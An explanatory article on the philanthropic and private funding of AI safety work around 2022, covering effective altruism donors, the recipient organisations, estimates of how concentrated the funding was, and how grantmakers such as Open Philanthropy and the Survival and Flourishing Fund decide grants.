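# Who paid for AI safety: concentrated philanthropic and private money around 2022

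## The donors, the movement and the organisations they funded

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers look for ways to make a system pursue the goals its designers intended, or test it for dangerous abilities before release. Others work on laws, company practices and agreements between states. The field has no agreed definition, so a funding estimate that includes all research on reliable software will be far higher than one limited to work on preventing catastrophes. In the years around 2022, a few very rich people supplied most of the money that came from outside the AI companies, and nearly all of them had ties to a movement called effective altruism.

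### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. In an explainer that The Standard published in October 2026, AFP traced the movement's roots to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make larger sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how effective charities are. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asked people to give at least 10 percent of their income to fight global poverty.

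The movement came to AI through a second idea, longtermism, which holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its proponents reason that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, and that there could be vastly more of them. Human extinction would prevent all those future lives, so they argue that even a small cut in its probability could do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity. The rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had worried since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The two movements came to share many members.

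Effective altruism has no membership roll, which complicates every estimate of its funding. In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), written for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd counted only donors who give explicitly as part of the movement. He left out the Gates Foundation and called the boundary "very vague". 80,000 Hours is a careers charity within the movement and takes grants from the movement's large donors.

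### Why private donors came first

In 2015, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), later one of the largest funders of AI safety, investigated the subject and found few others working on it. Its write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists one large gift, $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston. Two research institutes each had budgets of about $1 million a year. The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, roughly ten times Musk's gift.

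Governments and investors spent far more on AI in general than funders spent on AI safety. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* put US National Science Foundation funding for "information and intelligent systems", the category closest to AI, at about $195 million in 2016. Equity deals with AI start-ups came to about $5 billion that year, according to provisional figures. Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending on AI safety at perhaps $6.6 million, or about one dollar for every 750 that investors put into start-ups. The Future of Life Institute paid for Farquhar's research, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, first published it.

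In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky, who by then led Open Philanthropy, made the case for filling the gap. He judged the cause by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little money others already give, and tractability is how much further progress new money can buy.

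He judged importance by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. By this he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but misuse or an accident could also cause a global catastrophe. He thought the stakes were so high that AI still ranked ahead of the other causes he had examined, even after he discounted for a one-in-ten chance. This part of the case does not depend on longtermism, because a catastrophe within 20 years would harm people already alive.

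On neglectedness, Karnofsky knew of no private funder of Musk's size, and he thought the interested government funders worked "under heavy constraints". His main reservation was tractability, because the technology might be a century away and work done in 2016 might prove useless. He answered that philanthropy is well suited to slow work, because a donor can support a small field for years and train people in it, so that experts exist when the problem becomes urgent.

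Coefficient Giving (2025) later added an economic explanation. A company that makes its AI more capable is rewarded at once, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people, so competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety. Governments could correct this in principle, but Karnofsky thought in 2016 that regulation would probably be unhelpful or even harmful at that stage, so he did not wait for them to act.

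These reasons are the funder's own, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's closest technical advisers and the EA community might be an "echo chamber" that inflated the importance of the cause. The 2015 write-up had named Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, as one of Open Philanthropy's two main advisers on it. As a check, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers with whom it had no strong ties, seeking out sceptics in particular, and had 25 conversations. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few well-known researchers whom it suspected of deep scepticism declined to talk, which weakens the result.

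### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. He and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, set up the foundation Good Ventures and told GiveWell early on that they aimed to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. According to GiveWell (2017), whose board includes Tuna, Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017. Good Ventures supplies the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend the grants. By November 2025 the staff had directed more than $4 billion of the couple's money, most of it to causes other than AI.

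Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his fortune as a co-founder of Skype. He became a major donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, and co-founded two others, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with about $2 million from his donations. The SFF, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects and evaluates applications, and the donors decide where their money goes. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* put the expected total for the late 2021 round, whose donors were Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, at $8 million to $12 million.

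Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, which effective altruists call earning to give. He gave mainly through the FTX Foundation, whose longtermist programme, the Future Fund, operated from February 2022 until FTX went bankrupt that November. In 2024 a US court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

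The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is much smaller. It pools gifts from many individuals with money from larger funders, including Open Philanthropy, and typically makes grants in the tens of thousands of dollars. Many of these grants support a single researcher or cover a few months' pay for someone who is retraining. Because part of the LTFF's budget comes from the big donors, adding its grants to theirs can count the same money twice.

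### The recipients

Research nonprofits came first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley worked on the mathematics of how a highly capable machine might reason and choose. At the end of 2016 it had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, which made it the largest technical group in the field, according to Farquhar. Such nonprofits don't charge tuition or sell products, so their budgets depend almost wholly on gifts.

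Some of the funded groups were based at universities, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Grants to universities bring academic standing and a supply of doctoral students, but the money often takes months to pass through the administration.

Policy institutes study what governments and companies should do about AI. Examples are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The value of their advice depends a good deal on whether officials regard it as independent of whoever paid for it.

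AI companies also do safety research while building the systems that give rise to the concern. Farquhar estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and OpenAI perhaps one. He estimated that each cost roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, far more than a nonprofit paid. When a researcher moved from MIRI to DeepMind, measured spending on AI safety therefore jumped, even though that person might be doing much the same work. Companies mostly raise money by selling shares. The notable exception is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and took a large grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

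### A grant and an equity stake

A donor who gives $10 million to a research nonprofit gets no ownership stake in return. Before giving, the donor can set terms on what the money is for, when each instalment is due and what the nonprofit must report, and can occasionally secure a seat on its board. Once the money is paid, the donor's strongest remaining influence is the prospect of another grant, which an organisation with one large funder can hardly afford to lose. The donor does not get the $10 million back, however the research turns out. If the donor later goes bankrupt, the estate may try to recover the gift (a clawback), but any money recovered goes to the donor's creditors.

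If the same donor buys $10 million of new shares in an AI start-up at a price that values the whole company, including the new money, at $100 million, the donor owns 10 percent. Over the following years, the company sells more shares to other investors, which might reduce the donor's stake to 6 percent. If the company is then worth $5 billion, the stake is worth $300 million, and if the company has failed, the stake is worth nothing. The donor's influence depends on the type of shares, since some carry votes or the right to name a director and others carry neither. To turn the stake back into cash, the donor must find a buyer, which can be difficult while the company is private and is much easier once its shares trade on an exchange.

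A philanthropist can both invest and make grants. Moskovitz and Tuna set up an investment firm, Good Ventures LLC, alongside their foundation, and according to Inside Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*, the firm donates its earnings to the foundation. Successful investments therefore fund more grants, but the arrangement can also give the same people a financial interest in a company while they pay for research on the dangers of its products. Several of the donors described above came to hold shares in Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei co-founded, and Bankman-Fried was an early investor.

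### The money before 2022

The table that CEA published with Farquhar's post shows spending on AI safety of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. For 2017 it shows $9.09 million, a forecast that Farquhar called "a very loose guess"; his chart shows $10.5 million for the same year, partly because it includes an assumed $1 million for rationality training. For 2019, Todd at 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million, roughly a tenth of the $416 million he attributed to the whole movement, while global health received 44 percent. Funding clearly grew fast, but the apparent quadrupling between 2017 and 2019 is not a precise rate, because Farquhar and Todd counted different things. Farquhar tried to record money when it was spent, and he included the safety teams at companies. Todd averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019 and added a guess for everyone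 else. His average includes 2017, which he considered an unusually high year, partly because of the OpenAI grant.

By mid-2021 the movement no longer lacked money. In a companion post for 80,000 Hours that July, Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism across all causes. About $39 billion of it was the wealth of Moskovitz and Tuna and of the founders of FTX. He called the figures extremely rough and had not checked them with the donors. Annual giving was around $420 million, or about 1 percent of the total. At a 2020 meeting of EA leaders, the median participant had thought 3 percent was about right, which on $46 billion would be nearly $1.4 billion a year.

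Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with numbers he described as semi-made-up. In his example, a movement has $50 billion and 7,500 members, and its donors employ 30 percent of them at $100,000 each, which comes to $225 million a year. If the capital yields 2 percent after inflation and other allowances, it produces $1 billion a year, leaving $775 million. The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, leaves only $125 million. The example ignores computing costs and anyone the donors might hire from outside the movement, so it surely overstates the surplus. Still, it explains why people who could find good projects and evaluate them quickly had become scarcer than the money to fund those projects.

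Much of this money existed only as the market value of shares and cryptocurrency. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80 percent of its value in a crash or to a competitor, and that selling a large part of such holdings could bring down their price. When he wrote, the founders of FTX had no foundation and had so far given only millions of dollars a year, but he expected their giving to reach hundreds of millions eventually. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund.

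## How concentrated the funding was, and how it is estimated

When the Future Fund opened, Open Philanthropy was already the largest grantmaker in AI safety. How far ahead it was depends on which money you count. The usual estimates come from people close to the field who add up the grants that funders publish. Stephen McAleese broke down 2022 funding by funder in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023). He posted it on the forums of the effective altruist and rationalist communities, whose money he was counting, and said he aimed to help readers find funding.

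### Adding up the grant databases

McAleese counted research on "reducing risks from advanced AI", including risks to human survival. He left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation, which kept a lot of money out of his total. In 2022 the British public research funder UKRI announced £117 million, about $150 million, for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" among its priorities. McAleese describes the programme but does not count it, though it is larger than everything he attributes to the four main funds that year.

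For those four funds he worked from published grant records. A typical record, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, lists the recipient, a focus area ("Potential Risks from Advanced AI"), an amount ($5,160,000) and an award date (November 2022). Adding up such records by year assigns the whole of a grant to the year it was awarded. For example, the $11 million that Open Philanthropy awarded to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 all counts towards that year, though it was for five years of work. The average Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety was $1.7 million and the median only $265,000, so a few large awards greatly affect the annual total. Open Philanthropy's database also had a separate heading for "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and a count restricted to the AI heading would miss any grants for training AI safety researchers filed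 there.

McAleese estimated that AI safety received about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the Future Fund, $7 million from the SFF and $5 million from the LTFF in 2022. The LTFF granted about $10 million in all, and he estimated that half of it went to AI safety. He counted Future Fund grants only up to the start of August, because recipients had to return many later grants after the bankruptcy. He warned that $32 million could still be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants in its database.

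Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022. McAleese subtracted these gifts from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice, so his chart attributes some of Moskovitz and Tuna's money to the LTFF.

McAleese's largest omission from his chart is a single gift of cryptocurrency, worth $665 million, that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. It was more than five times the four funds' combined grants in 2022. Leaving it out is defensible if the aim is to measure what people spent on AI safety in a given year, since an institute can hold such a gift for a long time. But his figures therefore describe the flow of grants and give little information about who held the money for future ones.

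### Company and university spending

The safety teams inside AI companies do not appear in any grant database, so McAleese estimated what they would cost if they were nonprofits. He guessed how many people worked on safety at each company, multiplied that number by a median salary, and roughly doubled the result to cover overheads and computing. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on tax returns, which showed total expenses of 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research.

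McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on AI safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The inputs are uncertain. He put Anthropic's safety team at 10 to 40 people and entered $600,000 per person, although doubling the $360,000 salary he assumed gives $720,000. He thought the total was probably too low, because companies spend far more on computing than nonprofits do. The estimate was also out of date by his January 2025 update, which recorded a rise in investment in Anthropic from $1.5 billion to over $7 billion but still used the 2023 headcount of 164 in the calculation.

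Funding for university research is even harder to estimate. McAleese's lower bound was $220,000 a year, which covers only academics linked to effective altruism, and his upper bound was $64 million. He settled on about $1 million because he reasoned that the large donors already paid for most academic groups working on AI safety, and he had already counted those grants. Another estimate he cites puts the academic contribution roughly level with that of effective altruism, because universities do so much work on related topics such as the robustness and transparency of AI systems. The two estimates differ mainly in how much weight they give to research that was not aimed at catastrophic risk.

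### The calculation for 2022

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest funder's share, which is its grants divided by total grants. It does not reflect how the rest is split. If one donor gives 60 percent, the measure is the same whether one other donor gives the remaining 40 percent or forty donors give 1 percent each.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration in markets, takes every funder into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

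H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares more weight. If n funders give the same amount, each share is 1/n and H is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. The effective number of funders is therefore 1/H, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. H is also the probability that two dollars picked at random from the field's grants came from the same funder.

McAleese's figures for 2022 add up to $117 million, or $85 million without the Future Fund.

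| Funder | Grants, 2022 | Share | Share squared | Share without Future Fund | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73M | 62.4% | 0.389 | 85.9% | 0.738 |
| Future Fund | $32M | 27.4% | 0.075 | – | – |
| SFF | $7M | 6.0% | 0.004 | 8.2% | 0.007 |
| LTFF | $5M | 4.3% | 0.002 | 5.9% | 0.003 |
| Sum (H) | | | 0.470 | | 0.748 |

With all four funds, H is 0.470 and 1/H is 2.13, so the field was about as concentrated as if two equal donors had paid for everything. Without the Future Fund, H is 0.748 and 1/H is 1.34. The Future Fund, with about six months of recorded grants, was the main reason the field had more than one large source of money.

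Open Philanthropy supplied 40 percent of the LTFF's grant money. Counting that money as Open Philanthropy's only raises its share from 62 to 64 percent and lowers the effective number from 2.13 to 2.04. Including companies and universities changes the result far more. Adding McAleese's $32 million for company teams brings the total to $149 million and lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 49 percent. Adding his upper bound for universities as well would lower it to 34 percent. The figures therefore support the claim that one donor couple supplied most of the philanthropic money in 2022, but they don't establish that the couple paid for most AI safety work.

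### Grants, investments and running totals

Press figures from the same period are much larger. The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) put spending by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues on the dangers of AI at more than $530 million. According to *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI*, from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, this total included both grants and investments, given or promised to over 70 organisations.

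About $500 million of this was one investment in Anthropic. PYMNTS's *It's Not Just FTX* gives that amount for the stake bought by FTX's venture arm. Subtracting it leaves roughly $30 million for all other recipients, close to the $32 million that McAleese found in the grants database. The match is only rough because the newspaper's total is a minimum and includes promises.

Adding the two kinds of payment together gives a misleading picture of the field, because FTX received shares in return for its $500 million and Anthropic could spend the money on building and selling its models as well as on safety research. If the investment counted as AI safety funding, the 2022 total would rise to $617 million, with 86 percent from FTX and 12 percent from Open Philanthropy. The effective number of funders would be 1.3, about the same as in the calculation without the Future Fund, but the largest funder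 would be Bankman-Fried instead of Moskovitz.

Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reports that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million. That total covers all causes, so it is compatible with $32 million for AI safety.

The Open Philanthropy figure most likely to mislead is a running total. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported for the news site Semafor that the grantmaker had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, and argued that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside the movement. She gave no period for the spending, but the sum fits Open Philanthropy's total AI safety grants up to then, which McAleese put at $307 million in 2023 and $336 million in his later update. If it were read as annual spending, it would be four and a half times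 McAleese's figure for 2022.

### The years after FTX

The calculation without the Future Fund did not predict 2023 well. In McAleese's update, Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety fell to about $46 million that year, while the SFF's rose to about $30 million, including a new programme called Lightspeed Grants that Tallinn mainly funded. With $4.3 million from the LTFF, the total was about $80 million, nearly a third less than in 2022. Open Philanthropy's share was only 57 percent because Tallinn gave much more.

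McAleese's table by funder gives a total of $111.2 million for 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $13.2 million from the SFF. That total is almost back to the 2022 level, but it includes funders that the earlier count left out, among them the US National Science Foundation ($10 million), an OpenAI grant programme ($9.9 million) and a fund set up by AI companies ($3 million). The three surviving funds gave about $81 million, 31 percent less than the four funds had given in 2022. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that the wider category of longtermist and existential-risk funding fell 13 percent between 2022 and 2024.

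For 2024, McAleese recorded $19.86 million in SFF grants for all causes, but the SFF's own website lists $41 million. If AI safety received the same proportion of the larger sum, Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropic grants that year would be 62 percent instead of 72 percent.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged its dominance in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which it published a month before becoming Coefficient Giving. It wrote that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and it wanted other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to act on the growing value of technical safety work, and a newer fund supported some of that work in the meantime. Open Philanthropy wrote the post to persuade rich donors to give with its advice, so it had a reason to stress the need for more donors. Its statement about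 its own share is still credible because it agrees with every count of the grants.

Estimates of the field's size still differ widely. In the same post, Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI, at least four times McAleese's total. Open Philanthropy did not itemise its estimate, which covers security as well as safety and may include grants that no public database lists.

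### Newer funders

The most recent estimate is in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund, a grant platform that appears in its own table, put Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $409 million and those of seven other funders at about $157 million. The Coefficient Giving figure is about six times McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024, at least partly because Manifund counts all of two programmes, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks.

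The shares are less sensitive to this than the totals. The table below applies the 2022 calculation to each later list.

| Year and funders counted | Total | Largest share | H | Effective number (1/H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, four funds | $117M | 62% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2022, without Future Fund | $85M | 86% | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 2023, three surviving funds | $80M | 57% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2024, philanthropic funders | $88M | 72% | 0.55 | 1.8 |
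| 2024, with government and company programmes | $111M | 57% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 2025, Manifund's list | $566M | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026, expected, without OpenAI Foundation | $1,602M | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2026, expected, whole list | $1,852M | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |

Philanthropic money was no less concentrated in 2025 than in 2022. Counting only Coefficient Giving's AI programme would lower its 2025 share from 72 to 67 percent, still above the 62 percent that Open Philanthropy had when the Future Fund was operating. Its share was 92 percent among the three funds that survived from 2022, but newcomers kept the overall figure lower. The largest newcomers were Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and directed about $60 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that gave about $30 million. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces a grants database that Manifund also built, reports over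 700 funders since 2003, but most of them may give very little and so barely affect H.

Manifund expects the mix of funders to change substantially in 2026. Coefficient Giving would still be the largest, giving $1 billion, but Longview would direct $200 million, and Macroscopic and the European foundation Astralis up to $100 million each. These figures are plans and best guesses. An earlier 2026 edition of the bulletin listed $350 million for Longview, because Manifund had doubled a half-year figure from Longview's website. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is its budget for all catastrophic risks, and its public database showed only about $287 million for 2026 by the autumn, although that omits at least one grant of $160 million. If Coefficient Giving spent $600 million of its budget on AI safety and the other funders provided what Manifund expects, its share would be 41 percent. If it spent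 the full $1 billion on AI safety, and Longview and the OpenAI Foundation provided half of what Manifund expects, its share would be 61 percent.

### Companies and governments

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for much of the expected change. Manifund recorded nothing from it for 2025 and expects $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it had described in June as nearly final. Its money reduces the field's reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna but makes recipients depend on an AI company's financial success.

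Other company funding often comes as goods or services. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund excludes this commitment from its table and does not estimate what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese's figure of $32 million a year, based on staff numbers from 2023, can't substitute for the missing estimate.

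Governments were nearly absent from the early counts but have since become important funders. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, which is more than McAleese's total for 2024. He mentions this money but leaves it out of his table. He does include the US National Science Foundation's programme of $20 million over two years, though a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems act as intended. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders also contribute to it, but the partners have not published what each of them paid, so outsiders cannot divide the sum between public, company and philanthropic money. Public spending makes the field as a whole less dependent on one couple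 than the philanthropic shares suggest, but neither McAleese nor Manifund gives the total needed to calculate by how much.

### One donor behind several funds

Even the philanthropic shares for 2026 may overstate how diverse the funding is, because they sort money by fund instead of by donor. The SFF had been Tallinn's giving vehicle and the main alternative source of grants since 2022, but in 2026 Moskovitz joined it as a second funder and supplied nearly half of its main round, $29 million of the $63 million recommended. He also pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Manifund lists separately. If these sums come on top of Coefficient Giving's budget, sorting by donor raises the couple's share only slightly, from 54 to about 56 percent.

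New donors often rely on the same advice. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security. These donors count as separate funders in any calculation of H, even when Open Philanthropy's staff found and recommended the projects.

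## How grants were decided and what dependence on one donor did

Few recipients of Open Philanthropy's grants had applied through a public call. Usually a staff member had noticed them and got in touch.

### From first contact to payment

Open Philanthropy's *What "Open" means to us* (2021) lists four stages of a grant: investigation, conditional approval, formal approval, and evaluation and close. Coefficient Giving's newer *Grantmaking Process* adds a check before these stages, which staff call "strong interest". Toner had already described this check in *Our Grantmaking So Far* before 2017, when she managed the process for Open Philanthropy.

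A grant usually starts with one employee, the grant investigator, who comes across a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. The investigator can then drop the idea without asking anyone. To go further, the investigator writes a short case for the grant, which a manager or another senior colleague has to approve. Toner explained that Open Philanthropy did not want people to spend much time on a request that its senior staff had no interest in funding. Staff often skip this check when they renew a grant at about the same size, or when the applicant has already submitted a proposal through an open call.

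A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year grants take four to six months. The investigator asks what the work would achieve, what might go wrong and what the applicant would do with a smaller or larger sum, and can still decide against the grant.

An investigator who still favours the grant sends a longer write-up to their manager and the senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks and seldom need anything more from the applicant. Their approval is "conditional" because the company that employs most of the staff generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to a body that holds the money, which may be Good Ventures or an outside charity such as the National Philanthropic Trust. That body makes its own legal checks and may refuse, but more than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone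 through. In most of the exceptions, the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone.

The donors' foundation therefore hardly ever used its veto at the last stage, but the 99.5 percent covers only grants that staff had already decided to recommend. If staff know that Good Ventures won't pay for some kind of work, they have no reason to recommend it, and the grant is never counted.

Most recipients get their money quickly. In 2024 the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for American nonprofits, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for foreign universities.

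How closely Open Philanthropy's leadership examines a grant depends on how much it trusts the investigator. In March 2017 the organisation quantified this trust in what it called the 50/40/10 rule. A programme officer who recommended $20 million in grants had to persuade senior staff of the case for at least $10 million of it. For up to $8 million more, it was enough that senior staff could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last $2 million needed only a basic check that the grants would not create risks for Open Philanthropy.

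Coefficient Giving's *Projects, People and Processes* gives the reason for delegating so much. A family giving away a fortune usually lacks deep knowledge of the causes and does not work on any of them full-time. The programme officer knows far more than the family, and the applicant knows far more than the programme officer. If the family made the decisions, the people who know the least would therefore be deciding.

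The drawback is that an applicant's prospects depend on a few people and how busy they are. In September 2023 only one grantmaker at Open Philanthropy worked mainly on technical AI safety, and the organisation had too few staff to evaluate every plausible AI grant. A researcher whom that grantmaker had no time to consider got the same result as one who was turned down.

Coefficient Giving does not ask most recipients for a formal report after paying a grant. The investigator checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. When the grant is about to end and the recipient is eligible for another, the investigation starts again, with more attention to what the recipient has done since the last one.

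### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has outsiders, called recommenders, judge applicants. In its S-process (the S stands for simulation), Tallinn picks the recommenders partly by judgement and partly by chance. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), twelve people served that year. Some stayed anonymous, and the others included Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours and the writers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz.

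Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant (its marginal utility), rather than voting on grants. In the software, a recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the sum at which more money would stop being useful, and the shape of the curve between those points. A program then allocates the budget $1,000 at a time. At each step, it simulates one recommender giving the money to the applicant for whom it would do the most good by that recommender's estimates, given what each applicant has already received from everyone.

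Suppose a donor has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders, Anna and Ben, equally. To keep the arithmetic simple, the donor gives money in steps of $100,000. The table shows the value each recommender puts on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Institute | 7, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Magazine | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 1 |

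Anna goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, a payment she values at 10. Ben then gives $100,000 to the magazine, a payment he values at 9. Anna values a second payment to the laboratory at 6 and a first payment to the institute at 7, so she gives $100,000 to the institute. Ben values a second payment to the laboratory at 3 and a second payment to the magazine at 5, so he gives the last $100,000 to the magazine.

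The magazine ends up with $200,000, twice as much as either of the others, although Anna thinks it worthless. If the program had averaged the two sets of numbers and funded the highest averages, the laboratory would have received $200,000 and the magazine $100,000. The donor could get the same result by giving Anna three turns for every one of Ben's. In the real software, the donor also sets a declining curve for each recommender, so a recommender who has already directed a lot of money gets fewer turns after that.

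The SFF wanted its process to favour projects that excited at least one recommender. In 2024 it recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute even though two recommenders asked to disown the grant publicly. It also allocated $1.69 million of that year's $19.01 million in recommendations through a simulated "synthetic mean recommender", which averaged everyone's numbers.

The curves can reward applicants for convincing recommenders that they could spend a great deal. In an earlier version of the software, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line unless the recommender changed the curve's shape. If two applicants' first dollars are each worth 10, but one applicant could use $200,000 and the other $1 million, and the budget runs out when the next dollar is worth 5, the first gets $100,000 and the second gets $500,000.

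A sceptical manager at Open Philanthropy could stop a grant, but no single SFF recommender can. Tallinn can stop one, because he picks the recommenders, decides how much weight each gets and, in 2024, adjusted the final amounts himself. The SFF process collects many opinions, but only for as long as Tallinn finds them useful.

### Renewals, refusals and exits

One of the SFF's 2024 recommenders thought that the groups Good Ventures supported often got about 80 percent of their money from it. If Good Ventures stopped funding such a group, the remaining donors would have to give five times as much as before to keep the group the same size, compared with twice as much if Good Ventures had supplied half the budget.

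In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy tried to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy stopped paying into the fund directly and instead offered to match other donors' gifts, up to $3.5 million. By September, the fund expected to fall short by about $450,000 a month over the next six months, partly because of this change.

When the largest grantmaker, with the most staff, passes over a project, other donors may take this as a judgment of its quality and be put off too. Often that would be a mistake, because the staff may have had no time to look at the project or may have known that Good Ventures did not fund such work. An outsider can't easily tell why a project was passed over.

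The groups that Good Ventures will not fund also compete for money from the few remaining donors. The SFF expected to give $5 million to $15 million in its 2024 round and ultimately gave $19.86 million. Even so, the same recommender estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funded.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to make its refusals less damaging. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed recommended grants beyond the $34.92 million that Tallinn was expected to give. Other donors could then see that these projects had missed out because the budget was limited, not because the recommenders disliked them.

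### The withdrawal of 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one field it supported. It also no longer planned, by default, to enter new causes in the near term. It explained that it had expanded quickly and that its leaders no longer had the time and energy to engage with so many strategies. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and that it was not a judgement on the recipients' work.

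Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes in its announcement. Open Philanthropy gave one example of a new field that its staff had wanted to explore and that Good Ventures would not fund: research on "digital minds", or whether AI systems might one day matter morally. People who knew the affected groups also listed the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and efforts to build the rationalist community. Much of this is outside AI safety, but in October 2025, a month before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy mentioned an exclusion closer to the field: some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but did not suit Good Ventures.

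Without a list of who had lost funding, a donor who wanted to step in had to find out by word of mouth. Good Ventures said it hoped others would take over the work, but this made it harder for them to do so.

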